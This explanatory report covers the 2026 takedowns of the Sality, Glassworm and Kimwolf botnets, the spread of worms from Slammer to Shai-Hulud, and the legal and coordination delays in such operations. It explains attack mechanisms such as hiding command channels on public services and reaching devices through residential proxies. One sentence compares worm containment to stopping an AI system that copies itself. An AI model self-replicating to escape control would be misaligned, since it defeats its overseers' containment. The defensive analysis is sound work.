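Microsoft wore TrickBot down by having each new server switched off within hours. This method works poorly against a botnet with no controlling server, such as Sality, or one that can replace two million lost machines in a couple of days, such as Kimwolf. Defenders disrupted both in 2026. They also disrupted Glassworm, whose operators posted their servers' addresses in public places that no hosting company controls. Europol traces its work on Sality back nine years, whereas defenders disrupted Glassworm and Kimwolf within months of discovering them.

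### Sality's peer lists

Sality appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. A peer-to-peer version followed in early 2008, according to *SoK*, a 2013 study of such botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues. This version's only function was to install other malware. CrowdStrike, the security company that did the technical work of the takedown, reports in *Peer Pressure* (2026) that the malware it installed was mainly EggJagger for the last eight years. When a user copies a cryptocurrency address, EggJagger replaces it with the operator's own, so a victim who doesn't check the address sends the money to the operator.

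Sality machines got their orders from one another, not from a server as Qakbot's machines did. The orders came as lists of web addresses to download from or as complete files. The malware installed only payloads that carried the operator's digital signature, so defenders could not send it an uninstaller the way the FBI had with Qakbot. But they could interfere with which machines connected to each other.

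Each machine in the Sality botnet kept a limited list of "super peers", infected machines that anyone on the internet could contact directly. Most of the botnet sat behind routers and firewalls that blocked incoming connections, but those machines could still contact a super peer. On one day in November 2012, Rossow and colleagues contacted machines in the larger of Sality's two networks, and 8,244 addresses answered. In the same 24 hours, 912,090 addresses contacted a fake peer that the researchers had planted in that network. Fewer than 1 percent of the addresses were therefore open to direct contact.

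Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checked whether the peers on its list were still online. A peer gained reputation when it answered correctly and dropped off the list after repeatedly failing to answer. Machines recommended only peers with a high reputation and let newcomers replace only those with a low one, which made it hard to fill the lists with fake peers.

On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike used this routine against the botnet, starting with the super peers. It sent messages that invalidated the genuine entries on their lists, then replaced those entries with its own sinkholes. CrowdStrike has not published the exact messages, but Rossow and colleagues had described one that would work. They sent a super peer an announcement that appeared to come from a machine on its list but gave a different port, the number a computer uses to direct incoming traffic to the right program. The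 super peer saved the wrong port and could no longer reach that machine.

Machines behind firewalls could not receive such messages, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks. The sinkhole then wiped the machine's peer list. A computer that is switched on makes 36 rounds of checks a day, so any machine that already had a sinkhole on its list would have been cut off quickly. The others first had to get a sinkhole's address from another peer, and Sality machines shared only one address at a time. Rossow and colleagues had planted their fake peers three weeks before measuring, to give the addresses time to spread. CrowdStrike may have needed a similar lead time.

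Cutting the machines off from one another was not quite enough, because some still held a recent list of download addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American authorities seized domains linked to Sality, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe.

### Two weaknesses that lasted

Sality verified the signatures on payloads but did not authenticate its peers, so any reachable machine that answered in the right format could join the network. Rossow and colleagues argue that all peer-to-peer botnets have this problem, because authenticating peers securely would require a central authority, and operators choose a decentralised design to avoid one.

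The second weakness, particular to Sality, was that its operator could not update the protocol, the set of rules by which infected machines communicated. Sality infected other programs' files, and CrowdStrike argues that a new version would therefore have competed with the old one for the same files and split the botnet. Sality's history supports this argument. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how version 3 downloaded files, but version 3 continued beside it as a separate network. In 2012 Rossow and colleagues still saw more than nine times as many addresses in the older network as in the newer one.

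Security companies broke up the second version of Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, in March 2012 by manipulating its peer lists. Krebs on Security relayed reports that its operators had a third version running within hours. By contrast, a method that worked against Sality in the laboratory would still work years later.

### Nine years of work on Sality

Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, according to its statement, as relayed in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). It helped police forces find and take down infrastructure as parts of the network came to light in different countries. In the last weeks before the action, the partners held weekly calls. This sounds more like a series of smaller measures followed by a short period of intense planning than nine years of preparation for one day.

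Much of the technical knowledge was even older. An undated account by Symantec describes a researcher's plan to join the network with a fake client and estimate its size. By 2013, Rossow and colleagues had got their own sinkholes high reputations in the network and seen them spread to many machines behind firewalls. One of those colleagues, Tillmann Werner, already worked for CrowdStrike and was still speaking for it about Sality in 2026.

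The delay was partly technical. The 2013 study found no way to remove genuine, well-regarded peers from the lists kept by machines behind firewalls, which made up most of the botnet, and it described the design as "extremely resilient". CrowdStrike has since evidently solved this problem. Werner told Reuters that the disruption took extensive reverse-engineering and was the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

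The law was also an obstacle. *Re* (Fatherlaptop, 2012), a post on a security mailing list, quotes an anonymous writer who claimed in March 2012 that taking down version 3 would be easy but illegal. Police could have removed that obstacle, at least in their own countries, if they had thought Sality worth the effort.

They had reasons to put other cases first. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000, or less than $20,000 a year, far less than the ransomware fees that Qakbot's administrators collected. Sality had also shrunk, from a peak that Europol puts at up to a million machines to little more than 15,000 by August 2026.

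Low priority therefore probably explains most of the nine years. The protocol had not changed since before 2013, and a well-funded team seems unlikely to have needed until 2026 to finish work that was already so far along. But CrowdStrike has not published the date it began preparing this operation, so the actual lead time could be anything from a few months to several years.

Waiting even made the job easier, since 15,000 machines are less work to isolate than a million. But it left the operator able to launch attacks. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Sality flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv. The operator built the program for another attack, on a cryptocurrency exchange in September 2023, only seconds before uploading it.

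### How final the disruption was

The Justice Department confirms that CrowdStrike and its partners carried out the sinkhole operation. Europol counted 11 million internet addresses, not computers, so CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* is wrong to report that Sality infected more than 11 million devices.

CyberScoop also reports CrowdStrike's view that the botnet cannot be recovered. But The Record says it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild, and The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026) says there is no guarantee that the takedown will last. The authorities announced no arrests, and CrowdStrike believes the operator is in the Russian region of Bashkortostan.

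The missing authentication may also help the operator, because if super peers accept any machine that answers correctly, they should accept new ones the operator sets up. Rossow and colleagues found that super peers recovered quickly when researchers isolated them one at a time, because other machines still knew their addresses. CrowdStrike will probably have to keep its sinkholes running until owners have cleaned their computers. The Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to warn the owners.

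The legal basis is less clear than in the Qakbot case. The Justice Department's announcement covers the domain seizures but mentions no warrant for sending false peer information to other people's computers around the world. CrowdStrike changed only the malware's list of peers, which is a smaller intrusion than installing a file, as police did against Emotet. Rossow and colleagues note a similar justification for sinkholing, which is that infected machines already exchange messages with one another.

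### Glassworm's four control channels

Glassworm infected the computers of software developers, whose passwords can give an attacker access to programs that many other people use. Its operators disguised malware as extensions for code editors and hid it in packages of reusable code. They also used stolen logins to plant malicious code in more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share their work.

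CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes four channels through which infected machines received instructions:

- Solana is a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that nobody can alter afterwards. The operators wrote their servers' addresses in the memo fields of transactions.
- BitTorrent's distributed hash table is a directory that many users' computers hold jointly. The malware looked up its settings there under keys built into its code.
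- The operators put encoded server paths in the titles of Google Calendar events.
- Rented servers delivered the malware itself.

The defenders had to disrupt all four channels at once because the public ones led infected machines to the servers. If they had seized only the servers, the operators could have rented new ones and posted the addresses. If they had blocked only the calendar, the malware could have found the addresses through Solana or BitTorrent. Four channels is still a manageable number. If defenders have a 95 percent chance of disrupting each one independently, their chance of disrupting all four is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent, compared with about 0.6 percent for 100 separate servers.

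CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver carried out the takedown at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. CrowdStrike says all infected machines now contact an address it controls. Google could presumably remove the calendar events, since it runs the service, and a hosting company can stop renting a server to a customer who breaks its rules. Neither needs to know who the criminals are. CrowdStrike does not explain how it dealt with Solana, where nobody can delete the old entries and the operators could in principle add new ones.

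The company presents the case as proof that such strikes can succeed "without requiring years of judicial process". It also credits law enforcement authority in the same list of lessons, but names no agency that took part. The claim is plausible for cutting a botnet's communications, but it doesn't cover arresting the operators, whom CrowdStrike places in Russia, or recovering stolen passwords. Developers still have to change those passwords and remove the malware.

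The result has had less outside confirmation than that of the Sality operation. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) mostly restates CrowdStrike's account. The size of the botnet is also disputed. Patch Day Alert's *GlassWorm's botnet is down, but the technique it proved still works* reports that the security company Koi observed about 35,800 downloads of the malicious extensions, but the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, attributed a meaningful share of them to bots. Patch Day Alert adds that extensions still update themselves and run with all the developer's privileges, so another group could get in the same way.

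Researchers flagged the first malicious extension on 17 October 2025, just over seven months before the takedown. One of CrowdStrike's published detection rules was last modified on 13 March 2026, so the company's analysts had been studying the malware for at least ten weeks when they acted against the botnet.

### How Kimwolf got behind home routers

Kimwolf infected Android devices, mainly cheap television boxes, and used them for flooding attacks and relaying other criminals' traffic. It spread through residential proxy networks, which rent out households' internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from someone's home. The household often doesn't know that an app or a television box has added it to such a network.

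A proxy service is supposed to stop customers from reaching other devices inside the home. Krebs on Security (2026) explained on 2 January that most services did this by refusing requests for the numerical addresses that home networks use. Kimwolf's operators instead requested a domain name that they had set to point to one of those addresses, and the proxy looked up the name and forwarded the request. Many television boxes shipped with a diagnostic tool switched on that accepted commands without a password, so the attackers could then install their malware.

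This made the botnet very hard to destroy by seizing servers. Benjamin Brundage, the student who founded the security company Synthient, watched Kimwolf recover from an earlier takedown attempt. It grew from almost nothing to two million infected devices in a couple of days, using a single proxy company, IPIDEA. At that rate, Kimwolf could have recovered over a weekend from a police operation that took a year's work.

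### Private warnings, then publication

Synthient captured a Kimwolf payload on 1 December 2025, which confirmed how it was spreading. On 17 December Brundage warned 11 proxy providers, intending to give them at least a few weeks before going public. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that IPIDEA fixed the flaw on 28 December, 27 days after the confirmation and 11 days after the warning. The fix also blocked the operators' newest payload before Synthient could capture the whole program.

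The most important repair was therefore in place before the public disclosure of 2 January 2026, although the approaching publication may have made the company act faster. The disclosure then reached people whom private emails had not. Synthient offered a page where anyone could check their internet address, a list of commonly infected television boxes and a test for other proxy services. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) judged that the disclosure had curbed Kimwolf's spread "somewhat". The disclosure could not clean devices that were already infected, and some proxy providers may not have closed the gap.

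Disclosure also had a drawback. Brundage had worried that publishing too early would teach the method to more criminals, since only a handful seemed to know it. Krebs on Security reported that by March several new botnets were copying the method and competing for the same devices. The Justice Department independently confirms that one other botnet, JackSkid, also reached devices behind firewalls. Some imitators may have learned the method from the published report and others by watching Kimwolf. Publishing after IPIDEA's repair at least kept imitators from using the route that Kimwolf had used most.

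Synthient sells help with detecting proxy networks, so it has a commercial interest in its findings, but outside evidence supports the main ones. Spur, another company in that business, tested IPIDEA and its resellers and confirmed the flaw. The Chinese security company XLab counted at least 1.8 million infected devices, close to Synthient's figure of two million. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf IP addresses a week, so counting addresses instead of devices would have made the botnet look six times as large.

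### The March seizures

On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices. Some of their attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second, and some hit the US Defense Department's network.

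Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators on the same day. In late February, Krebs on Security had identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core Kimwolf operator. Its sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other main suspect. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* notes that the authorities did not formally announce any arrests. More than 20 companies and organisations helped, including Synthient and XLab.

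The order of events probably helped the takedown. IPIDEA had closed Kimwolf's main route to new devices nearly three months before the police acted, so the operators could no longer count on it to replace two million devices in days. If the police had acted in early December, they might have had to start again within the week.

### Comparing the lead times

None of these three operations has a published date for when police opened a case. The table therefore uses the earliest relevant date for each, so the intervals measure different things.

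| Botnet | Starting point | Disruption | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Europol's support begins, 2017 | 31 August 2026 | About nine years |
| Glassworm | First malicious extension flagged, 17 October 2025 | 26 May 2026 | Just over seven months |
| Kimwolf | Aisuru used to seed it, October 2025 | 19 March 2026 | About five months |

Kimwolf's start date is uncertain. Krebs on Security puts it in October, but Synthient describes the botnet as highly active from early August, which would make the interval seven and a half months.

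Glassworm and Kimwolf depended on services that legitimate companies ran, which saved defenders a lot of time. Google and IPIDEA could change their own systems without a court order or a request to another country. Sality stored its payloads on ordinary websites, but its machines found each other without any company's help, so CrowdStrike had to break the botnet through Sality's own protocol.

Both newer botnets were also urgent threats, because Glassworm was stealing access to software that other people would install and Kimwolf was taking part in some of the largest flooding attacks on record. Researchers were already watching when the botnets spread. Synthient's decoy devices picked up Kimwolf's probes on 12 November, weeks before anyone had confirmed how it worked.

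The defenders working against Glassworm also saved time by not trying to arrest anyone. The Kimwolf suspects were in Canada and Germany, where police could reach them without waiting for a suspect to leave Russia.

Preparation for the March seizures may have taken longer than five months. Aisuru had been active since late 2024, about 15 months before the seizures, and investigators may have been working on it before Kimwolf existed. If so, they already had partners and part of a case when Kimwolf, the faster-growing botnet, appeared.

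## Computer worms that left no time to prepare

The defenders who disrupted Kimwolf had about five months from its first appearance, but some computer worms have left far less time. A worm is malware that spreads by itself. Every machine it infects starts looking for others to infect, so its growth depends on how many machines it has already infected. Loaders such as Emotet and Qakbot, by contrast, spread mainly because somebody kept sending malicious emails, so their growth depended on how hard their operators worked.

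### The cost of a delay

While a worm still has plenty of vulnerable machines to infect, the number of infections doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is d, a delay of T multiplies the number of infections by 2^(T/d). The table gives this factor for three doubling times. The shortest is that of Code Red, a worm from 2001.

| Delay | Doubling every 37 minutes | Doubling every day | Doubling every week |
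|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.1 | 1.03 | 1.004 |
| 8 hours | About 8,000 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 10 days | No machines left to infect | About 1,000 | 2.7 |

If a worm's infections double every day, they grow by a factor of 1.3 during eight hours spent checking a plan, which may be acceptable if the check avoids a mistake. In ten days, they grow by a factor of about 1,000. With weekly doubling, they grow by a factor of only 2.7 in ten days. Police could spend 29 months on Emotet partly because it was not doubling all that time.

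The rule stops working when the worm begins to run out of machines, which is called saturation. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper, describe the whole course of an outbreak with an equation from epidemiology:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones. At first i is close to zero, so growth is exponential with a doubling time of ln 2/β. When i reaches one half, half the vulnerable machines the worm finds are already infected, so each infected machine causes new infections at half the original rate. The curve eventually flattens because few uninfected machines remain to protect, and further delay then adds few infections.

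For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, β = rN/2^32, where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses.

### Slammer, 2003

Slammer started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Months later, many defenders had still not installed it.

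Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured the outbreak by monitoring traffic to several networks, including one that was otherwise unused. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected addresses, which they considered a minimum.

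The worm was this fast because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and, unlike Code Red, did not have to wait for each target to reply. An infected machine could send copies as quickly as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for β gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured value.

Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds if it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds. It took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks. This traffic also caused most of the damage, since Slammer carried no destructive code. It contributed to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, and disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

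Many network operators reacted within an hour, which was quick for a Saturday. They blocked the port that Slammer used, which was safe because few important services needed it. Moore and colleagues found that the filters reduced the traffic but did nothing to limit the spread. Saturation had stopped the worm well within the hour. An hour is about 424 doublings at Slammer's initial speed, which would have given a number of infections with 128 digits if growth had continued.

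Moore and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that defences against such worms have to be automatic. They also described a worse case, in which a worm that fell silent after ten minutes could have left its author with 75,000 machines to use later, many of which defenders might never have identified.

### How fast and how widely to block

*Internet Quarantine* examines what an automatic defence would have to achieve. Its simulations start with a worm like Code Red. There are 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each one sends ten probes a second once infected. Every other machine learns of an infection after a fixed reaction time and immediately starts blocking. The defence succeeds if, in at least 95 percent of runs, the worm has infected no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

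The simulations compare two ways of blocking a worm. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to detect each new infection separately. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, so one detection is enough to stop every copy.

Blacklisting worked only if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, because an infected machine took an average of 2^32/(10 × 360,000) seconds, or just under 20 minutes, to find its first victim. An outbreak dies out if defenders block each machine before it infects another, and otherwise grows. Content filtering gave defenders two hours to react, but it fails against a worm that keeps changing its code, because each copy may need a new filter.

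Faster worms leave less time to respond. Against a simulated worm sending 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer had fewer machines to infect but sent more probes, and by the formula it spread nearly as fast as the simulated worm.

These results assume that everybody takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial defences with the two-hour reaction time. The Code Red-like worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines when three-quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic, but less than 5 percent when the 40 largest internet providers filtered all the traffic that passed through them.

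Even the 100 largest providers could not contain a worm that sent 100 probes a second. It infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines however quickly the providers reacted, because about 1 percent of the paths between those machines bypassed the providers. If those paths were spread evenly, about one probe a second from each infected machine would still have got through, and the number of infected machines would have doubled roughly every two hours.

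The exact thresholds apply only to the internet of 2001 and to worms that choose addresses at random. A worm that starts with a list of vulnerable machines would spread faster. But the 20-minute limit exists because defenders have to stop each copy before it makes, on average, one more, and the same would be true of an AI system that copied itself.

### Conficker, 2008 to 2009

Conficker gave defenders more time. Microsoft released an emergency patch on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared on 21 November. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a Rendon Group study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites SRI International's measurements of the worm's spread. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to get into SRI's monitored network, mostly because of older malware. By nine the next morning, the rate had doubled more than five times in 15 hours, to 115,000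 an hour.

One security company estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then a second version of the worm was also guessing weak passwords and spreading on USB sticks.

Each infected machine calculated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to fetch instructions from them. Researchers worked out the calculation, so they could produce the same names in advance and register them before the author did. As with Sality, a signature check prevented researchers from sending an uninstaller, but they could keep the author from reaching the machines by registering the names.

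The method was expensive. The security company FireEye had tried it against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008 but ran out of money after about two weeks. Another company, Support Intelligence, began registering 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), registering that many commercially would cost thousands of dollars a day.

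Defenders organised only in the third month of the outbreak. On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation set up a mailing list. On 3 February, people from Microsoft, the FBI, security organisations and the main domain registries met at a conference in Atlanta that happened to be about threats to the domain name system. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, agreed to waive its fees. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days.

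Two weeks is very fast for such an effort, but many members already knew each other from earlier cases, and three companies managed all five domain endings that the first version used. The group also benefited from the restraint of the worm's author. SRI estimated that Conficker had infected more than a million computers by late December, and the author could have used them to attack before the group existed.

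The worm's author responded to the blocking with a new version in late February. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings, most of them for individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries to block them. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, reports that some registries refused to act without a court order. When the list of names changes every day, waiting even one day for a court is a serious delay.

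Before that deadline, the group twice failed to register a name from the older lists, on 10 and 17 March, and more machines updated to the new version. Nearly a million switched in total. The group had dealt with about 20,000 names since the Atlanta meeting, at 500 a day, and missed only those two. But every machine with the relevant older version tried every name on its daily list, so one missed name was enough to reach all of them.

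With the new list, a single mistake by the defenders mattered less. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so the author could reach about 1 percent of the machines in a day by registering one name. With 100 names, the share would have been 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The change created far more work for the defenders, but the author now needed them to miss many names to reach most of the machines.

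The Rendon Group reports that the working group blocked all the domain names on 1 April and that nothing happened that day. A week later, the worm's author updated the machines infected with newer versions through a peer-to-peer channel that needed no domain names. The update installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. The blocking worked better against older versions. As far as the working group could tell, machines infected with those versions received no further instructions.

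A year after Conficker's release, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of its older versions, and the group considered not having cleaned them its biggest failure. Its members had to keep blocking domain names for as long as those computers remained infected. ICANN did make its improvised fee waiver a standing procedure.

### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was more urgent because it encrypted a computer's files soon after infecting it and demanded a ransom. It spread on Friday, 12 May 2017, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, the worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). The NHS's technology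 agency had sent critical alerts about the patch in March and April.

The researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the WannaCry worm without knowing it, as he recounts under his online name in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). The outbreak began at about nine in the morning British time. Hutchins came back from lunch at about half past two, got a copy of the worm from a colleague and ran it on a test system. The worm tried to contact a domain name that nobody owned, so he registered the domain.

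WannaCry was built to quit if it could reach that domain. After Hutchins registered it, newly infected computers that could reach it did not encrypt their files or spread the worm. He discovered this only hours later. Shortly before half past six, one of his employees examined the code and concluded that the registration had triggered the encryption. Another researcher had just posted the opposite. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm twice, once with the domain reachable and once without.

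The official response was slower. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and activated its emergency plan at 6:45 p.m., by which time the domain was already stopping the worm. The health department had written a plan for cyberattacks but never rehearsed it locally, so hospitals did not know whom to call. Many had lost or switched off their email, so staff resorted to WhatsApp.

Of the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out of their devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes these regions suffered most because the worm reached them early in the day, before the registration. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack came on a Friday, which limited the disruption because most family doctors' practices close at weekends.

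Registering the domain was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such names in the previous year to track malware. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to do it. It was luck, however, that the registration stopped the worm instead of merely showing where it was. Hutchins thinks the worm's developers meant the domain check to detect analysts' test systems, some of which answer requests for any domain, but mistakenly used one fixed name.

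Anyone could still remove the check and release the worm again, but luck continued to limit the damage. In *WannaCry new variants detected*, msuiche describes registering the domain of a follow-up version and mentions a copy without the check that could spread but not encrypt. *The WannaCry hangover*, published by Sophos two years later, counts more than 12,000 variants. All 2,725 that Sophos analysed could bypass the check, but almost all the variants it found were too damaged to encrypt anything. They were still moving between unpatched computers, and Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts to spread in August 2019.

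Defenders cannot plan on an attacker making a mistake, but Hutchins could exploit this one within an afternoon because he already had a test system, servers to receive the traffic and a habit of registering unclaimed domains without asking permission.

### Shai-Hulud, 2025

Shai-Hulud spread through software developers' accounts instead of scanning the internet. It appeared on npm, the GitHub-owned registry where developers publish packages of reusable JavaScript code. A security company disclosed the outbreak on 15 September 2025, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

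When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access keys. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains that the worm then logged in to npm as that developer and inserted its code into other packages. Anyone who installed those packages could spread the worm further. The victims included the security company CrowdStrike.

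Official counts of the affected packages differ. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reports over 180, while CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), published on the same day, reports over 500. The news digest Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* may explain the difference, as it reports that the worm infected 195 packages but published more than 500 malicious versions of them.

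The npm worm spread from one developer to the next through a registry that GitHub controlled, which gave GitHub an advantage that nobody had against Slammer. GitHub removed the infected versions and blocked uploads containing the known malware. Its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) also announced stricter logins and more limited access keys, and credited quick action by GitHub and package maintainers with preventing an "endless stream of attacks". GitHub has an interest in saying so, but the central registry clearly made the response easier. Conficker's opponents had needed more than 100 domain registries to cooperate.

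Removing packages did not recover the stolen passwords and keys, though, or stop anyone from writing another version. The security company Fortinet dates a second wave to 24 November, ten weeks after the first was disclosed. BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* lists hundreds of affected packages, including some from the software companies Zapier and Postman. In 2026 GitHub was still describing a pattern of attacks that quickly reached hundreds of projects.

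Faster removal would help, but it risks blocking harmless packages. GitHub scans every new package version for malware, but a person checks each detection before it acts. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day, so an automatic system that wrongly removed just 1 percent of them would block about 300 harmless packages daily. This risk makes it hard to automate the response to a worm nobody has seen before. Blocking further copies is much safer once analysts have identified the code, and GitHub could do that in September without having a person examine each one.

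## Where the preparation time went

German police spent 29 months preparing to take down Emotet, while Conficker's opponents organised in two weeks. The table compares the botnet takedowns. "Unknown" means that nobody involved has published the information.

| Target | First documented investigation | Action | Length of execution | Covert access | Legal route | Time to reconstitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
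| Avalanche | 2012 | 30 November 2016 | One day | Unknown | Criminal proceedings and domain seizures | Unknown |
| Emotet | 2017 (US), August 2018 (Germany) | 26 January 2021 | Hours unknown; removal on 25 April | Yes | Seizure orders, legal assistance, US remote-search warrants | 9 to 10 months |
| Qakbot | 2011; first dated undercover work May 2022 | 25 August 2023 | Mostly overnight; still under way on 29 August | Yes | US remote-search warrant; elsewhere mostly unknown | Unknown; the group soon attacked by other means |
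| Endgame, first round | January 2021 (Eurojust), 1 May 2022 (France) | 27 May 2024 | Three days | Unknown for most targets | Seven investigations, coordinated through Eurojust | Under a year for some targets |
| TrickBot | Early 2017 (ESET's tracking) | 22 September and 12 October 2020 | About four weeks | Apparently, by Cyber Command | Civil lawsuit; separate military operation | Two to three days after the first strike |
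| Sality | 2017 | 31 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Domain seizures; unknown for the sinkholing | Unknown |
| Glassworm | Unknown; first flagged October 2025 | 26 May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly unknown; companies acted on their own services | Unknown |
| Kimwolf | Unknown; first seen in autumn 2025 or earlier | 19 March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | US seizures of domains and servers | Unknown; a couple of days after an earlier attempt |

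Saying that preparation took years is most misleading for Qakbot and Sality, because both cases may have lain idle for long periods. It is wrong to say that the TrickBot takedown took hours, because Microsoft had individual servers switched off within hours but needed weeks to wear the botnet down. The Emotet seizures took a day, but infected machines kept downloading the police file for weeks.

### Necessary work, parallel work and waiting

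A preparatory task delays an operation only if the next step needs its result. Gaining access and mapping the network usually had to come first. The FBI needed the encryption keys to take over Qakbot's relays, and it had to find eight servers before it could ask a judge for copies of them. Mapping Emotet took nearly two years, which leaves roughly five of the 29 months for work that could not happen at the same time.

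Much of the work of building tools can overlap with mapping. Analysts can study malware samples as soon as they circulate, and Bitsight had its imitation bots for Amadey ready before the police action was organised. Only the last steps, such as inserting the right keys and testing the finished file, have to wait for access.

A court order that must name every server has to wait until investigators have mapped the whole botnet, but the German order against Emotet also covered servers that nobody had found yet, so the lawyers could work while the mapping continued. Partners can also hold most of their planning meetings during the mapping, although they can only settle the final list of targets at the end.

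Overlapping the jobs can save a lot of time, so adding up their durations exaggerates how long an operation needs. Suppose, hypothetically, that mapping takes 18 months, legal work nine, tools six and coordination four. Done one after another, they take 37 months. If the last three start during the mapping and are finished two months after it ends, the total is 20 months.

The rest of the time was spent waiting. The Avalanche partners put off their action day by at least eleven months to identify suspects. Dutch police could not hack Emotet's servers until a new law allowed it, seven months into the German case. In Endgame's first round, the investigations that finished early had to wait for the others, and the IcedID botnet was gone before the action. The Sality case probably waited longest, mainly because other cases mattered more.

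### How long legal assistance takes

Requests to other countries have a reputation for being slow. The best-known figure comes from the *T-CY assessment report* (2014), which found that replies normally took six to 24 months. The report is by the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which monitors the Council of Europe's treaty on computer crime. Countries abandoned many requests and the investigations that depended on them. The committee relied on a questionnaire, and most countries had no statistics, so the range reflects officials' experience rather than a measured average.

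Many of the causes of delay were mundane. Requests were incomplete, too broad or badly translated, or concerned something that was not a crime in the country that received them.

These delays do the most harm during mapping, when investigators may be unable to find the next server until foreign police have copied the current one. Three requests made one after another take 18 months if each takes six months, and six years if each takes 24 months. Ten seizure requests sent on the same day take only as long as the slowest one.

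Police can avoid some of this delay by talking to each other directly. The Cybercrime Convention Committee estimated that they shared information this way 10 to 50 times as often as through formal legal assistance. But courts often can't use this information as evidence, and a measure that needs a court order generally needs a formal request. The committee recommended that a country that receives a tip open its own investigation, so that it can gather the evidence under its own law and share it more easily. Several of the large takedowns grew out of parallel national investigations of this kind.

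Within most of the EU, prosecutors can now use a European Investigation Order, which obliges another member state to carry out an investigative measure unless it has a recognised reason to refuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/41/EU* (2014) allows 30 days to decide on an order and another 90 to carry it out, or about four months. The receiving country must act as fast as it would in a similar domestic case, and the sender can ask for a shorter deadline. Three orders in a row would take about a year if each took the full time allowed.

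The Council of the European Union's *Final report on the tenth round of mutual evaluations* (2024) draws on visits to the participating countries between January 2023 and April 2024. Several practitioners said the deadlines had made cooperation much faster, but some countries seemed to exceed them frequently. They blamed complex requests, backlogs, staff shortages and missing information. Senders often marked an order as urgent without explaining why or giving a date. The report has no average durations, so readers can't calculate from it how much time the deadlines have saved.

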